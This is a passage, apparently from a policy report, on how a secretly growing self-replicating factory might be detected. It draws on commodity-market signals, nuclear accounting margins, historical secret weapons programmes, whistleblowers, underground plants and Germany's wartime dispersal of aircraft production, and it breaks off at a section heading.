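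The table compares copper with two smaller markets, using the same 1 percent threshold. The amounts per tonne of factory are assumptions. The amount for reducers is based on one humanoid robot with four cycloidal reducers per tonne.

| Purchase | Amount per tonne of factory | World output per year | Mass at threshold, doubling yearly | Mass at threshold, doubling monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 50 kg | 23 million tonnes | 6.6 million tonnes (22.7 doublings) | 550,000 tonnes (19.1 doublings) |
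| Tungsten | 1 kg | About 80,000 tonnes | 1.2 million tonnes (20.1 doublings) | 96,000 tonnes (16.6 doublings) |
| Cycloidal reducers | 4 | 2 million | 7,200 tonnes (12.8 doublings) | 600 tonnes (9.2 doublings) |

Unless the factory made its own reducers or used a substitute, its purchases of reducers would reveal its growth nearly ten doublings before its purchases of copper did. Reducer makers would also be more likely than copper mines to recognise the change in demand, because they have far fewer customers.

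An extra 1 percent of demand for copper may be too little to reveal the factory through prices. If a 10 percent price rise led mines to produce 1 percent more and other buyers to use 1 percent less, that extra demand would raise the price by about 5 percent. Copper's price often moves that much within a month for ordinary reasons. Traders would see the rise, but they could attribute it to a strike, a new power grid or speculation.

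Yearly statistics would take even longer to show fast growth. When the monthly factory reaches 0.55 million tonnes, it is buying copper at a rate of 230,000 tonnes a year, but it has bought less than 28,000 tonnes in total, or about 0.12 percent of a year's supply. Its purchases over the previous 12 months would not reach 1 percent of a year's supply until about three doublings later.

At roughly 10,000 dollars a tonne, 230,000 tonnes of copper would cost 2.3 billion dollars a year. A private owner whose factory sold nothing would have to explain that spending to banks and investors, while a large government could put it in a secret budget.

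### Small gaps in large accounts

An owner does not have to hide every purchase if the ordinary accounts are uncertain enough to mask them. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) examines this problem for plutonium and enriched uranium. Inspectors can compare the amount a country says it has with the amount its records suggest it produced, but both figures contain errors. In the United States, the official estimate of plutonium acquired exceeded the amount accounted for by 2.8 tons, or 2.5 percent of the country's total production.

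The National Research Council calculates how much a country could hide within such errors. Suppose inspectors can estimate a stock of 100 tons to within 2 tons, with 95 percent confidence. If the country conceals 0.4 tons, a fifth of that margin, a purely statistical test has a 94 percent chance of missing the shortfall. By the same reasoning, the test would miss a 2-ton shortfall about half the time.

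Copper accounts are probably less exact than plutonium accounts, because thousands of companies buy, sell, store and recycle the metal. If analysts could balance the world's copper supply and use to within 5 percent, the factory's 230,000 tonnes a year would be a fifth of their margin of error. They would not have an even chance of noticing until the factory took 5 percent of supply, 2.3 doublings later. This assumes that they have no other evidence and that their errors are random.

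Because the margin is a percentage, more material can go undetected in a large programme than in a small one. The National Research Council judges that the United States and Russia could each conceal enough material for several hundred nuclear weapons from statistical detection, while Pakistan, Israel and India could conceal enough for one or two at most. Extra purchases are likewise harder to notice in a large economy. China uses more than half of the world's refined copper, so an additional 230,000 tonnes would raise its yearly use by less than 2 percent. The same amount would more than triple the yearly use of a country that normally bought 100,000 tonnes.

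Specialised parts are harder to hide among ordinary purchases, but a large manufacturing country may make them itself. Its government could buy them for the factory from domestic companies and tell those companies not to discuss the orders. Foreign analysts might then see only indirect effects, such as lower exports or longer waits for other customers.

A factory that mined its own ore and made its own parts would leave even less trace in the markets, whatever its size. But producing 230,000 tonnes of copper a year at today's typical ore grade takes about 51 million tonnes of ore, and satellites could photograph a mine large enough to supply it.

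## How secret nuclear and missile programmes were found

Secret nuclear and missile programmes are the best-documented attempts to hide large industrial projects from hostile states. They have usually aroused suspicion within a few years, but proof took longer, and effective action took longer still. In most known cases, investigators learned where to look from an informant, a defector or a suspicious purchase, then confirmed the lead with images or samples.

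The table lists eleven of them. Many of the dates are approximate, because intelligence agencies seldom publish what they knew and when.

| Programme | Start | Size | First outside suspicion | Confirmation | How outsiders found it | What they did, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | About 125,000 workers at its peak | 1942 | 1944–45 | Soviet spies | The Soviet Union set up its own bomb laboratory in 1943 |
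| Soviet bomb | 1943, full effort from 1945 | About 100,000 prisoners in 1950, plus soldiers and staff | Soon after the war | September 1949 | German scientists, published sources, then fallout from the first test | The United States chose to develop the hydrogen bomb within five months |
| Iraq before 1991 | About 1982 | Several thousand staff | Late 1970s, in general terms | Mid-1991 | Samples, a defector, imagery and inspections | Bombed some sites in a war over Kuwait, then dismantled the rest |
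| South Africa | 1970s | 1,000 weapons staff in all, at most 300 at a time | 1970s | March 1993 | A Soviet satellite, then South Africa's own announcement | Pressure over a test site within weeks, but South Africa still built six bombs |
| Libya | 1990s | Plant planned for 10,000 centrifuges | About 2000 | December 2003 | Informants and a seized cargo | Libya gave up the programme within three months of the seizure |
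| North Korean enrichment | Late 1990s | 2,000 centrifuges in one hall by 2010 | By 2002 | November 2010 | Purchases, then North Korea showed the hall to visitors | The United States and its partners stopped fuel-oil deliveries in 2002, but the programme continued |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | About 25 MW of heat, had it run | About 2005 | Early 2007 | Imagery, then photographs from inside | Israel bombed it about six months later |
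| Iran, Natanz | About 2000 | Halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | By 2002 | February 2003 | An exile group, imagery and samples | A pause after 14 months, UN sanctions after four years, bombing after 23 |
| Iran, Fordow | About 2006 | About 3,000 centrifuges | Before 2009 | September 2009 | Western intelligence, by methods mostly still secret | More sanctions after nine months, bombing after nearly 16 years |
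| Chinese silo fields | 2020–21 | About 300 missile silos | June 2021, in public | November 2021 | Private analysts using commercial satellite images | Nothing that stopped construction |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | Tens of thousands of staff | By 1979 | 1989–92 | A defector | Private protests in 1990, first visits in 1991 |

*Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a chapter of the National Research Council study that estimated how much plutonium a country could hide in its accounts, reviews the American record up to 2005. It concludes that US intelligence learned of every known nuclear weapons effort relatively early, well before the country involved had a bomb. That is generous for Iraq before 1991, where inspectors later found a much larger programme than agencies had believed.

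Discovery rarely stopped a programme quickly. Libya gave up under pressure, Israel bombed Syria's reactor, and defeat in war forced Iraq to let inspectors dismantle its plants. In the other eight cases, work continued after outsiders learned of it, sometimes with a pause.

Finding a project a year or two sooner might still change the outcome. The United States photographed Israel's Dimona reactor under construction in the late 1950s, but did not recognise it until at least two years after the digging began. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* suggests that earlier discovery might have ended the project, because the United States could have pressured France and Norway, which were supplying it.

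### Natanz, found before it enriched uranium

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site near Natanz. Private analysts in Washington then studied satellite images, which showed large halls being built below ground level, and concluded that the plant was for enriching uranium. Evidence of an Iranian centrifuge programme had been appearing in public since 1995, and American agencies may have known about the site before the announcement.

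IAEA inspectors visited a pilot plant in Iran in February 2003 and saw about 160 finished centrifuges. Later they wiped surfaces there with cloth and found particles of highly enriched uranium, although Iran said it had not enriched any uranium. The particles had come from Pakistan on second-hand centrifuge parts, which Iran had claimed to make itself. Iran then admitted that its centrifuge work went back to 1985.

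Outsiders found the plant because the exile group named its location. Images showed what kind of plant it was, and samples disproved the cover story. The discovery came about two years after construction began and before the plant could produce anything, but the programme behind it was already 17 years old.

The early discovery gave other states plenty of time, which they used mostly for negotiation, sanctions and sabotage. Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and Fordow in June 2025. Inspectors then lost the access they needed to check Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Such material is easy to hide once it has been made. The National Academies note that a house-sized building could hold enough for hundreds of weapons, and that the material's radiation is detectable only within about 100 metres.

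### Iraq before 1991, and the method nobody expected

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, Iraq began secretly working on uranium enrichment. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, in which huge magnets bend a beam of uranium atoms so that the lighter ones land apart from the heavier. The United States had used this process in the Manhattan Project and dropped it as wasteful. Western analysts who tracked Iraq's purchases were looking mainly for centrifuges.

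IAEA inspectors regularly checked the declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, throughout the 1980s. Iraqi scientists were doing secret work in other buildings on the same site, but the inspectors had almost no power to inspect those buildings. In January 1991 American aircraft bombed the main separation plant, at Tarmiya, without knowing what it was.

Several pieces of evidence exposed Iraq's secret programme after the war. Iraq had held foreign hostages at Tuwaitha, and laboratories found traces of enriched uranium on their clothes. A defector described the separation programme, and satellites photographed large metal discs that Iraqi crews were moving between sites. On 28 June inspectors caught up with a convoy carrying the equipment and photographed it while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the programme nine days later.

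Samples and a defector revealed Iraq's programme about nine years after work on it began. Inspectors could follow up only because Iraq had lost a war and had to let them in. Analysts had been looking for the wrong equipment, and those searching for a self-replicating factory could make the same mistake.

### Iraq in 2003, suspected of a programme it no longer had

The surprise of 1991 made American and British agencies reluctant to believe that Iraq had stopped its weapons programmes. Inspectors left in 1998, and for four years outsiders had few ways to check.

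In 2001 officials in Jordan seized part of an order for 60,000 strong aluminium tubes bound for Iraq. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, but specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly thought they were for artillery rockets. A defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had germ-weapon laboratories on lorries, a story he had made up. Documents about a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were forgeries.

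Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites and found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later. Their own search afterwards established that the programme had ended in 1991.

A seized purchase and a human source misled the agencies about Iraq, although the same kinds of evidence exposed other programmes. Inspectors reached the right conclusion, but the leaders who wanted war did not accept it. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of intelligence records from three countries, notes that Iraq kept its weapons plans ambiguous to deter Iran. Iraq had also deceived inspectors before, which made its denials hard to believe.

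A false alarm on this scale can slow the response to a real discovery. In 2007 Israel showed the United States photographs from inside Syria's reactor and asked it to bomb the site. President George W. Bush declined because his intelligence agencies were confident that the site was a reactor but not that it was part of a weapons programme. Israel then bombed it alone. Governments might similarly agree that a growing factory existed without agreeing that it was dangerous.

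### What the Soviet Union managed to hide

The Soviet bomb programme shows what a determined state can conceal over decades. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes ten closed cities that appeared on no public map. Guards patrolled double fences around them, and outsiders were not allowed even to pick mushrooms in the surrounding zone. In late 1947 more than 20,000 prisoners were building the plutonium complex at Ozersk. The authorities chose prisoners with years left to serve and sent them to remote camps afterwards so that they could not talk.

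In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, argued for putting the plutonium complex beside a lake, because a site elsewhere would need cooling towers, which would send up clouds of steam. His superiors worried that pilots could navigate by the lake. He replied that the area had many lakes of much the same shape, and his site was chosen.

Concealment worked best in the early years. US agencies knew soon after the war that a Soviet nuclear programme existed, and by 1948 they had identified the plants that would make the first bomb material. But according to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, the agencies considered 1953 the most probable year for the first Soviet test, which took place in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years.

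Soviet plants for producing bomb material were too large to hide from spy planes and satellites, and by 1965 the United States had identified every production centre. But Bukharin doubts that the CIA knew about the institutes and factories in Moscow and other cities that made the bombs' non-nuclear parts. Those buildings had no distinctive features, and a self-replicating factory's workshops would look more like them than like a plutonium plant.

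Analysts could also see a building without knowing what went on inside it. American analysts estimated fairly accurately how much electricity the Soviet enrichment plants used, but they didn't know how efficient the plants were, which they needed to know to estimate output. Meanwhile the Soviet Union was switching to centrifuges, which need far less electricity for the same work. A pilot centrifuge plant began running in 1957, and a full industrial plant was complete by 1964. In an estimate that year, US analysts judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely.

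Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on Soviet centrifuges, patented the design after he went home. Soviet officials did not object, because a protest would have revealed their interest, and they kept the new plants secret for about 30 years. If a self-replicating factory needed similarly less power for the same output, an analyst estimating its output from its power use could underestimate it many times over.

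Intelligence services found a country's intentions harder to judge than its buildings. In 1969 British intelligence promised its government six months' warning of an ordinary Indian nuclear test, but added that India could prepare a simple demonstration at short notice. Neither Britain nor the United States saw the preparations for India's 1974 test, although a researcher writing in Good Authority ranks American intelligence as the best at tracking nuclear programmes in the Cold War and British intelligence as the second best. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* finds that more information about a country's intentions did not in itself make assessments more accurate.

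### How small a secret plant can be

The National Academies compare two ways to make enough material for about ten bombs a year. A reactor producing plutonium would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city. Infrared satellites could see it, and the National Academies consider it practically impossible to hide. A centrifuge plant would need about 10,000 centrifuges, 10,000 square metres of floor and 300 kilowatts of power, like many ordinary commercial buildings. The reactor's heat output would be over 800 times the centrifuge plant's power use.

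If a seed factory has an embodied energy of 50 megajoules per kilogram and doubles every year, it would use 300 kilowatts at about 270 tonnes, after eight doublings from one tonne, and 250 megawatts at about 230,000 tonnes, after nearly 18. A factory that doubled every week would reach those power levels at about 5 tonnes and 4,400 tonnes. A centrifuge plant can keep making bomb material at 300 kilowatts for years, but a factory growing to the scale of world industry has to pass through both levels.

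Air sampling is another reason plutonium programmes are easier to detect than centrifuge programmes. Extracting plutonium from used fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to trap. An IAEA study found that continuous samplers could detect a small extraction plant more than 100 kilometres downwind. In a million-square-kilometre area of the Middle East, 26 stations would probably be enough to cover the places where such a plant could operate. A centrifuge plant making material for one bomb a year might release less than a gram of uranium, so the same stations could detect it in only a tiny fraction of the area.

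Samples taken at the site itself are much more powerful. An Israeli unit reportedly collected some at the Syrian reactor before the 2007 strike. But The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility* points out that such sampling is possible only with specific information about a site.

Baker (2023) likewise concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA learns of suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, which he calls irreplaceable. IAEA inspectors then confirm or dispel the suspicion. Inspections limited to declared sites missed secret plants in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

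After the shock in Iraq, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places. Baker finds no known major failure in countries that have accepted it, and no country has built a nuclear bomb while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But he calls the protocol nearly untested, because no state is known to have tried to build a secret enrichment plant or similar facility under it. The checks can also be slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with the protocol had undeclared activities.

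Inspectors can enter some ordinary factories under existing treaties, but only to look for nuclear or chemical weapons work. The Additional Protocol gives them access, with some qualifications, to any location in a country to take environmental samples. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to declare many commercial chemical plants and allows challenge inspections elsewhere. A self-replicating factory that did no nuclear or chemical weapons work would break neither agreement, so a visit might reveal little about how fast it was growing or why.

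### Whether AI will help the hider or the finder

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between technologies for hiding a bomb programme and for detecting one. In 2025, detection scores 50 and concealment scores 20. The concealment score then rises smoothly towards a limit of 120, while detection improves in occasional jumps, because governments tend to upgrade their methods after a crisis. The chance of discovery depends on the gap between the scores and never falls below 10 percent.

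The basic model assumes one secret attempt every 20 years. A second version assumes attempts become up to four times as frequent once hiding is clearly easier. The last column keeps that assumption but adds three large, early improvements in detection.

| Early doubling time of hiding ability | Undetected attempts expected in ten years | If easier hiding tempts more states | If detection also improves early |
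|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 | 0.17 | Almost 0 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 0.40 attempts means about a one-in-three chance of at least one, and 1.44 means about three in four.

These results depend mostly on when the score for hiding overtakes the score for finding. The chance of discovery is nearly 100 percent well before that date and close to its 10 percent minimum soon after. In the fastest case, the scores cross after about 13 months, leaving 8.9 years. Multiplying those years by 0.05 attempts a year and a 90 percent chance of escaping notice gives the 0.40 in the table. Allison and Herzog chose the scores by judgement and present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast.

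In the model's fastest case, without the extra temptation, the three improvements in detection lower the expected number only from 0.40 to 0.39. Allison and Herzog conclude that in that case, restricting the technology or giving states less reason to want a bomb would help more than buying better detectors.

To check their estimate of the rate of attempts, they count four secret efforts that other countries uncovered between 1991 and 2024. The true rate would be higher if there were other efforts that nobody uncovered.

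### Programmes missing from the record

If outsiders find each programme with probability *p* and have found *n* so far, they should expect to have missed about *n*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If they have found ten, that means about one missed programme when *p* is 90 percent and ten when *p* is 50 percent. The record shows how many programmes were found but not the probability of finding each one, so a long list of discoveries is compatible with having missed few programmes or many.

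*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives two reasons to think that few successful bomb programmes remain unknown. A bomb deters enemies and brings prestige only if others know about it, and new governments sometimes reveal what earlier ones hid. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them. Neither reason applies well to a growing factory. Its owner would gain most by keeping it secret until it was too large to stop, and if it took only a few years to grow, the government might not change in that time.

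Iran is a rare case in which the sites that outsiders missed can be counted. In early 2018 Israeli agents stole the archive of the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons project, which had stopped in 2003. *Unknown Amad Sites, Prior to the Nuclear Archive Seizure* (Albright and Burkhard, 2021) lists 20 main sites, nine of which had been completely unknown to Western intelligence and the IAEA. Those nine had escaped notice for about 15 years, even though Iran was one of the most closely watched countries in the world. But the other sites had been enough to reveal that a programme existed, so an owner with many sites must hide all of them to keep a programme secret.

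### Uranium, germs and ordinary machines

Nuclear inspectors can look for materials that have few other uses. A single particle of highly enriched uranium can disprove a government's account. The first IAEA inspections in North Korea, in 1992, showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. A factory that made furnaces and machine tools would leave the same iron dust, oil and slag as thousands of other factories.

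The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better guide to this problem. From 1973 an organisation called Biopreparat ran much of it under cover of civilian medicine and biotechnology. Germs for weapons are grown in the same kinds of tank used to make vaccines and antibiotics, and satellite images could not show what the tanks held. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Western scientists argued about the cause for years.

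The West learned the extent of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme, only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By then the programme was about 16 years old and employed tens of thousands of people. A factory that doubled every year would grow about 65,000-fold in that time.

At the other extreme, private analysts found China's missile silo fields within about a year of the start of construction. Silos for long-range missiles have a standard appearance, and these stood about three kilometres apart in a grid, under identical inflatable domes. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, whose group identified one of the fields, counts nuclear arsenals by combining satellite images with budgets, treaty data and documents obtained under freedom-of-information law, according to Carnegie Corporation of New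 York. The discovery did not slow construction, and in December 2025 the US Defense Department estimated that China had put missiles in more than 100 of the silos.

A self-replicating factory would at first resemble Biopreparat more than the silos. As its workshops multiplied, they could become as recognisable as the silos, but only to analysts who had learned what such a pattern of workshops meant.

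### Fewer people to talk

The National Academies call human sources the surest way to find hidden stocks of weapons. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona, made Israel's bomb programme public in 1986, and even Iraq and North Korea have had senior defectors. The Academies estimate that a secret production programme would need at least several hundred people, any one of whom could expose it.

Leaks have nevertheless been rare relative to the number of people employed. At least five people in the Manhattan Project passed secrets to the Soviet Union. If the project averaged 100,000 workers over three years, that is one spy for every 60,000 years of work. If Biopreparat averaged 20,000 staff over the 16 years before Pasechnik left, it had one senior defector in 320,000 years of work. At those rates, a factory with 300 employees would have one leak about every 200 to 1,000 years.

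This calculation is crude because it counts only the leaks that later became known and treats everyone as equally likely to talk. The people whose leaks mattered also knew far more than most. Klaus Fuchs worked on the bomb's design, and Pasechnik ran an institute. Automation would remove machinists and labourers before it removed the few people who understood the whole project. Foreign agencies could still try to recruit those few, but would first have to identify them.

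People with a secret also need a reason to reveal it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) finds that at least 87 percent of the whistleblowers it examined seem to have acted for moral reasons. Only 13 percent reported anonymously, and the same share received death threats. The cases come from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so they leave out everyone who stayed silent. Employees of a secret factory might see nothing wrong with making machines, at least until the factory began making weapons.

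Workers can reveal a site even if none of them talks. In 2021 Iran was building a new centrifuge hall inside a mountain near Natanz, where satellites could not see it. Defense One (2021) reports that Stanford analysts used AI tools to track the construction workers, and estimated that Iran would finish in 18 to 24 months. If robots that stayed on the site had done the building, the analysts would have had no workers to track.

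*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends protected channels for whistleblowers, better lie detection and sting operations, because secret AI research needs skilled people but little equipment that is visible from outside. A mature automated factory would be the opposite case, with a great deal of visible equipment and hardly anyone to question.

An intelligence agency might get from the factory's computers some of what it would otherwise learn from human sources. Israeli intelligence reportedly copied the photographs of Syria's reactor from an official's computer while he was visiting Vienna. A factory run by software would need detailed designs, production records and instructions for every machine, so an agency that broke into its network could learn more about it than most of the people who built Natanz knew about that site.

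## Hiding industry underground or across many sites

An owner trying to hide a growing factory might bury it or divide it among many small sites. Governments have tried both, often as much to protect factories from bombing as to keep them secret. Rock blocks cameras, but a buried factory still needs materials, power and cooling from outside. Each small site attracts less attention, but splitting a factory reduces its output and gives outsiders more places to find.

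### Buried factories since 1943

The table compares four underground plants and a military complex that China is building near Beijing. The figures for the later projects are approximate because their owners kept the details secret.

| Project | Space | Time to first output | What it produced | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mittelwerk, Germany | About 111,000 m² of usable floor | 4 to 6 months from August 1943, using existing tunnels | 600 to 700 V-2 rockets a month, against a target of 900 | Probably from prisoners of war and aerial photographs in 1944 |
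| Reactors near Krasnoyarsk, Soviet Union | Several million m³ | 8 years from 1950 | Plutonium from three reactors, the last of which ran until 2010 | American intelligence had identified the site by 1965 |
| Project 816, China | About 104,000 m² of floor and 1.5 million m³ | None in 17 years from 1967 | Nothing | China declassified it in 2002 |
| Fordow, Iran | Perhaps 3,000 m² of centrifuge halls | More than 5 years from about 2006 | Enriched uranium | Western intelligence, announced in 2009 |
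| Complex near Beijing | A site of about 6 km² | Under construction since about mid-2024 | Reportedly a wartime command centre, so no industrial output | Satellite images, published in January 2025 |

The Mittelwerk was a rocket factory inside a mountain near Nordhausen in central Germany. After British bombers hit the rocket research centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, Hitler ordered V-2 production moved underground. The builders took over a fuel store that already had long tunnels. Subterranea Britannica's *Nordhausen V2 Factory and Dora Concentration Camp* describes two main tunnels, each about 1,900 metres long, with 46 cross-tunnels between them.

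The SS forced concentration-camp prisoners to dig the tunnels. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*, the first 107 prisoners arrived on 28 August 1943, and rocket assembly began in late December. Thousands slept in the tunnels that winter while blasting continued beside them. Neufeld (2020), in *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor*, attributes at least 10,000 deaths at the Mittelwerk to the V-2, about twice as many as the rocket caused among the Allies. He adds that nearly all other underground plants in Germany and Austria were unfinished when the war ended.

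The best evidence on how much moving underground delays production comes from the *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) of the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an inquiry into what bombing had achieved. The report dates V-2 production at the Mittelwerk to February 1944, slightly later than the museum does, and says the plant was ready for full-time work only in August. Moving Junkers' aircraft-engine production into the same tunnels set it back three months.

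The aircraft maker Messerschmitt gave the Survey a comparison of a wooden factory in a forest and an underground one. The forest factory took two months to build and cost 700,000 reichsmarks for about 5,600 square metres of working space. After ten months, the underground factory had cost 4.1 million reichsmarks and was still unfinished, with about 2,500 square metres in use. Each square metre of working space had cost about 13 times as much underground as in the forest. The forest factory lost 50 hours a month to air raids, and the underground one lost none.

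The Soviet plutonium plant near Krasnoyarsk shows that a state can bury heavy industry if it accepts the expense. Bukharin records that more than 27,000 prisoners were working at the closed city there in 1953, five years before the first reactor started. The mountain protected the reactors, but American intelligence had found the site by 1965.

China's Project 816 was a plan for a similar plant inside a mountain at Fuling. About 60,000 soldiers and workers dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnels, but the government cancelled the project in 1984, before the reactor ever ran. Meanwhile, China built another plutonium plant, this one above ground, at Guangyuan. Work there began about two years later than at Fuling, and the reactor was running by the mid-1970s. It isn't clear from public records whether foreign agencies knew about Project 816 before China declassified it.

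The complex near Beijing became public much sooner, about six months after main construction began. In January 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of deep pits and at least 100 cranes about 30 kilometres south-west of the city. American officials told the newspaper they thought the complex would be a command centre at least ten times the size of the Pentagon. The images showed the digging but not what the finished rooms would contain.

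Long construction times would slow a self-replicating factory's growth. Without delays, the economy in the earlier example grows at 0.55 a year and doubles in 15 months. If each underground hall takes four years to build, materials sit idle for about two years on average before the hall opens. Growth then falls to 0.30 a year, and doubling takes 28 months. Robots might dig faster, but each doubling would require twice as much digging as the last.

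### Rock, entrances, power and deliveries

Digging out space for an underground factory produces a lot of rock. If the factory has about 10 square metres of floor per tonne of machinery, as in the earlier example of 1,024 tonnes on a hectare, housing it in halls 5 metres high means removing about 130 tonnes of rock per tonne of machinery. That is seven times as much as miners would move to get the iron and copper for the same machinery. Packing the machines five times as densely would reduce the figure to 26 tonnes, still more than the mining requires.

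The Mittelwerk would hold about 11,000 tonnes of machinery at the looser spacing. A one-tonne seed would outgrow it after 13 or 14 doublings, and after 20 doublings it would need 92 sites of that size.

Entrances limit how quickly people and goods can move in and out. In a salt mine near Magdeburg, 2,400 workers assembled aircraft nearly 500 metres down, and the lift was so small that it had to move shifts continually. Another company had to take large machines apart to get them down the shaft. Poor ventilation then made the mine so humid that its precision machine tools rusted. Robots wouldn't need to change shifts, but their factory would still depend on such tools.

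The engine maker Daimler-Benz had similar trouble in a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, where it planned to install 2,500 machine tools. The plant relied on local electricity, which failed whenever bombs damaged the power stations. In March 1945 a raid on a nearby railway bridge damaged the power cables, the main water plant and the access road, but did no serious damage inside the mine. The managers told the US Strategic Bombing Survey that an underground plant needed its own power, water, forge, foundry and assembly line. Such a plant needs much higher closure than an ordinary factory.

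A factory with high closure would still need deliveries of raw materials. At an embodied energy of 50 megajoules per kilogram, a factory that uses 100 megawatts (MW) builds about 173 tonnes of machinery a day, whatever its doubling time. The metal alone would fill about nine 20-tonne lorries a day. Ore would need many more, unless the factory sat directly above its mine.

### Why a 100 MW plant cannot lose its heat through rock

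Rock conducts heat slowly. If a hot factory lies at depth *d* and its temperature is Δ*T* above that of the surface, the steady flow of heat through each square metre of rock above it is

*q* = *k* × Δ*T* / *d*,

where *k*, the thermal conductivity, is about 3 watts per metre per degree for granite. Suppose the factory is 100 metres down and 50°C hotter than the surface, which is already uncomfortable for electronics. Each square metre then carries away 1.5 watts. To lose 100 MW this way, the factory would have to spread over 67 square kilometres, 600 times the usable floor of the Mittelwerk. Even at a depth of 10 metres it would need nearly 7 square kilometres.

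Heat also spreads sideways and downwards, but this helps a compact plant very little. A spherical cavern of radius *r* deep in the rock loses heat at a steady rate of 4π*kr*Δ*T*. With a radius of 100 metres and the same temperature difference, the rate is 0.19 MW.

Cold rock absorbs heat faster at first, but the flow falls as the rock warms, in inverse proportion to the square root of the time elapsed. After a year, a large wall kept 50°C hotter than the rock behind it would lose only about 13 watts per square metre, so the plant would need 7.6 square kilometres of wall.

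The plant must therefore send nearly all its heat out in air or water. If air leaves 20°C warmer than it enters, carrying away 100 MW takes more than 4,000 cubic metres of air a second. At 10 metres a second, the air would need about 415 square metres of openings to enter and the same area to leave, which is more than six tunnels the size of the Mittelwerk's main ones in each direction. Water carries heat better, and a stream of 2.4 cubic metres a second would be enough if it warmed by 10°C. Evaporating about 3,500 tonnes of water a day would also be enough.

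The reactors near Krasnoyarsk took their cooling water from the Yenisei, one of the largest rivers in the world. Two of them returned it to the river after a single pass, which left radioactive contamination downstream. Fordow needs far less cooling, but it still needs fresh air. When American aircraft bombed it in June 2025, they aimed most of their bombs at its ventilation shafts.

Even modest amounts of heat can show outsiders that a plant is working. According to an account cited by the National Academies, the United States confirmed in 1986 that a small North Korean reactor had started up by noticing steam from its cooling tower. That reactor stood in the open, but it would have had to release the same heat if it were buried. The Academies think a state might conceivably hide a plutonium extraction plant underground, but not the reactor that supplies it.

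Once a growing factory had reached 100 MW, each further doubling would require as much new cooling capacity as it already had.

### Germany scatters its aircraft industry

Germany moved some of its aircraft production early in the war but did not order the whole industry to disperse until February 1944, after American bombers had attacked factories deep inside the country for several days running. The plan was to replace 27 main aircraft plants with 729 small ones, and Germany had about 300 of the small plants by the end of the war. Between April and August 1944 it also spread engine production from about 51 plants to 249 locations.

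The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimates that bombing reduced German production by about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when Germany built 53,000. About half the loss came from direct damage and the other half from dispersing the industry and the inefficiency that followed. Dispersal therefore reduced output by roughly 9,000 aircraft, or 13 percent of what the industry might otherwise have built. The Survey adds that bombs would probably have destroyed at least as much production if the industry had stayed where it was.

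Most of the extra work was organisational. One of the industry's leaders estimated that dispersal required 20 percent more workers, including those who transported, inspected and handled materials. Every small plant needed its own tools and managers, production runs became shorter, and design changes had to reach hundreds of places. AI might manage dispersed plants much better, but they would still need duplicate tools and transport between sites.

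Germany could absorb these losses because it began with so much unused capacity. Most aircraft factories had worked a single shift, so the industry had at least twice the plant and equipment it needed. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) makes the same point about German industry in general. A self-replicating factory that put all its output into growth would have no such spare capacity.

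Dispersal did confuse Allied intelligence. Official Allied estimates put German aircraft production in 1944 at 22,440, but the German air force received 39,807. Allied analysts didn't know where many of the plants were, and they never found the exact location of any of the forest factories. The underestimate was serious for people planning air battles, but it amounts to less than one doubling. The Allies also knew all along that Germany was building aircraft, whereas the owner of a secret seed factory would have to hide its existence.

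Some parts still came from a single factory. Bosch, which made nearly all the magnetos for aircraft engines, spread its work across 70 shops around Stuttgart, but one plant in Karlsruhe remained the only maker of the armoured hose used in every type of aircraft. A dispersed seed factory could have the same weakness if all its sites depended on one chip plant.

The scheme eventually failed because aircraft parts had to travel between towns, sometimes over several hundred miles, while Allied bombing was wrecking the railways. In the last months of the war Germany began to concentrate production again, underground and in two enormous concrete bunkers, which were about half finished when Germany surrendered.

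### China's Third Front

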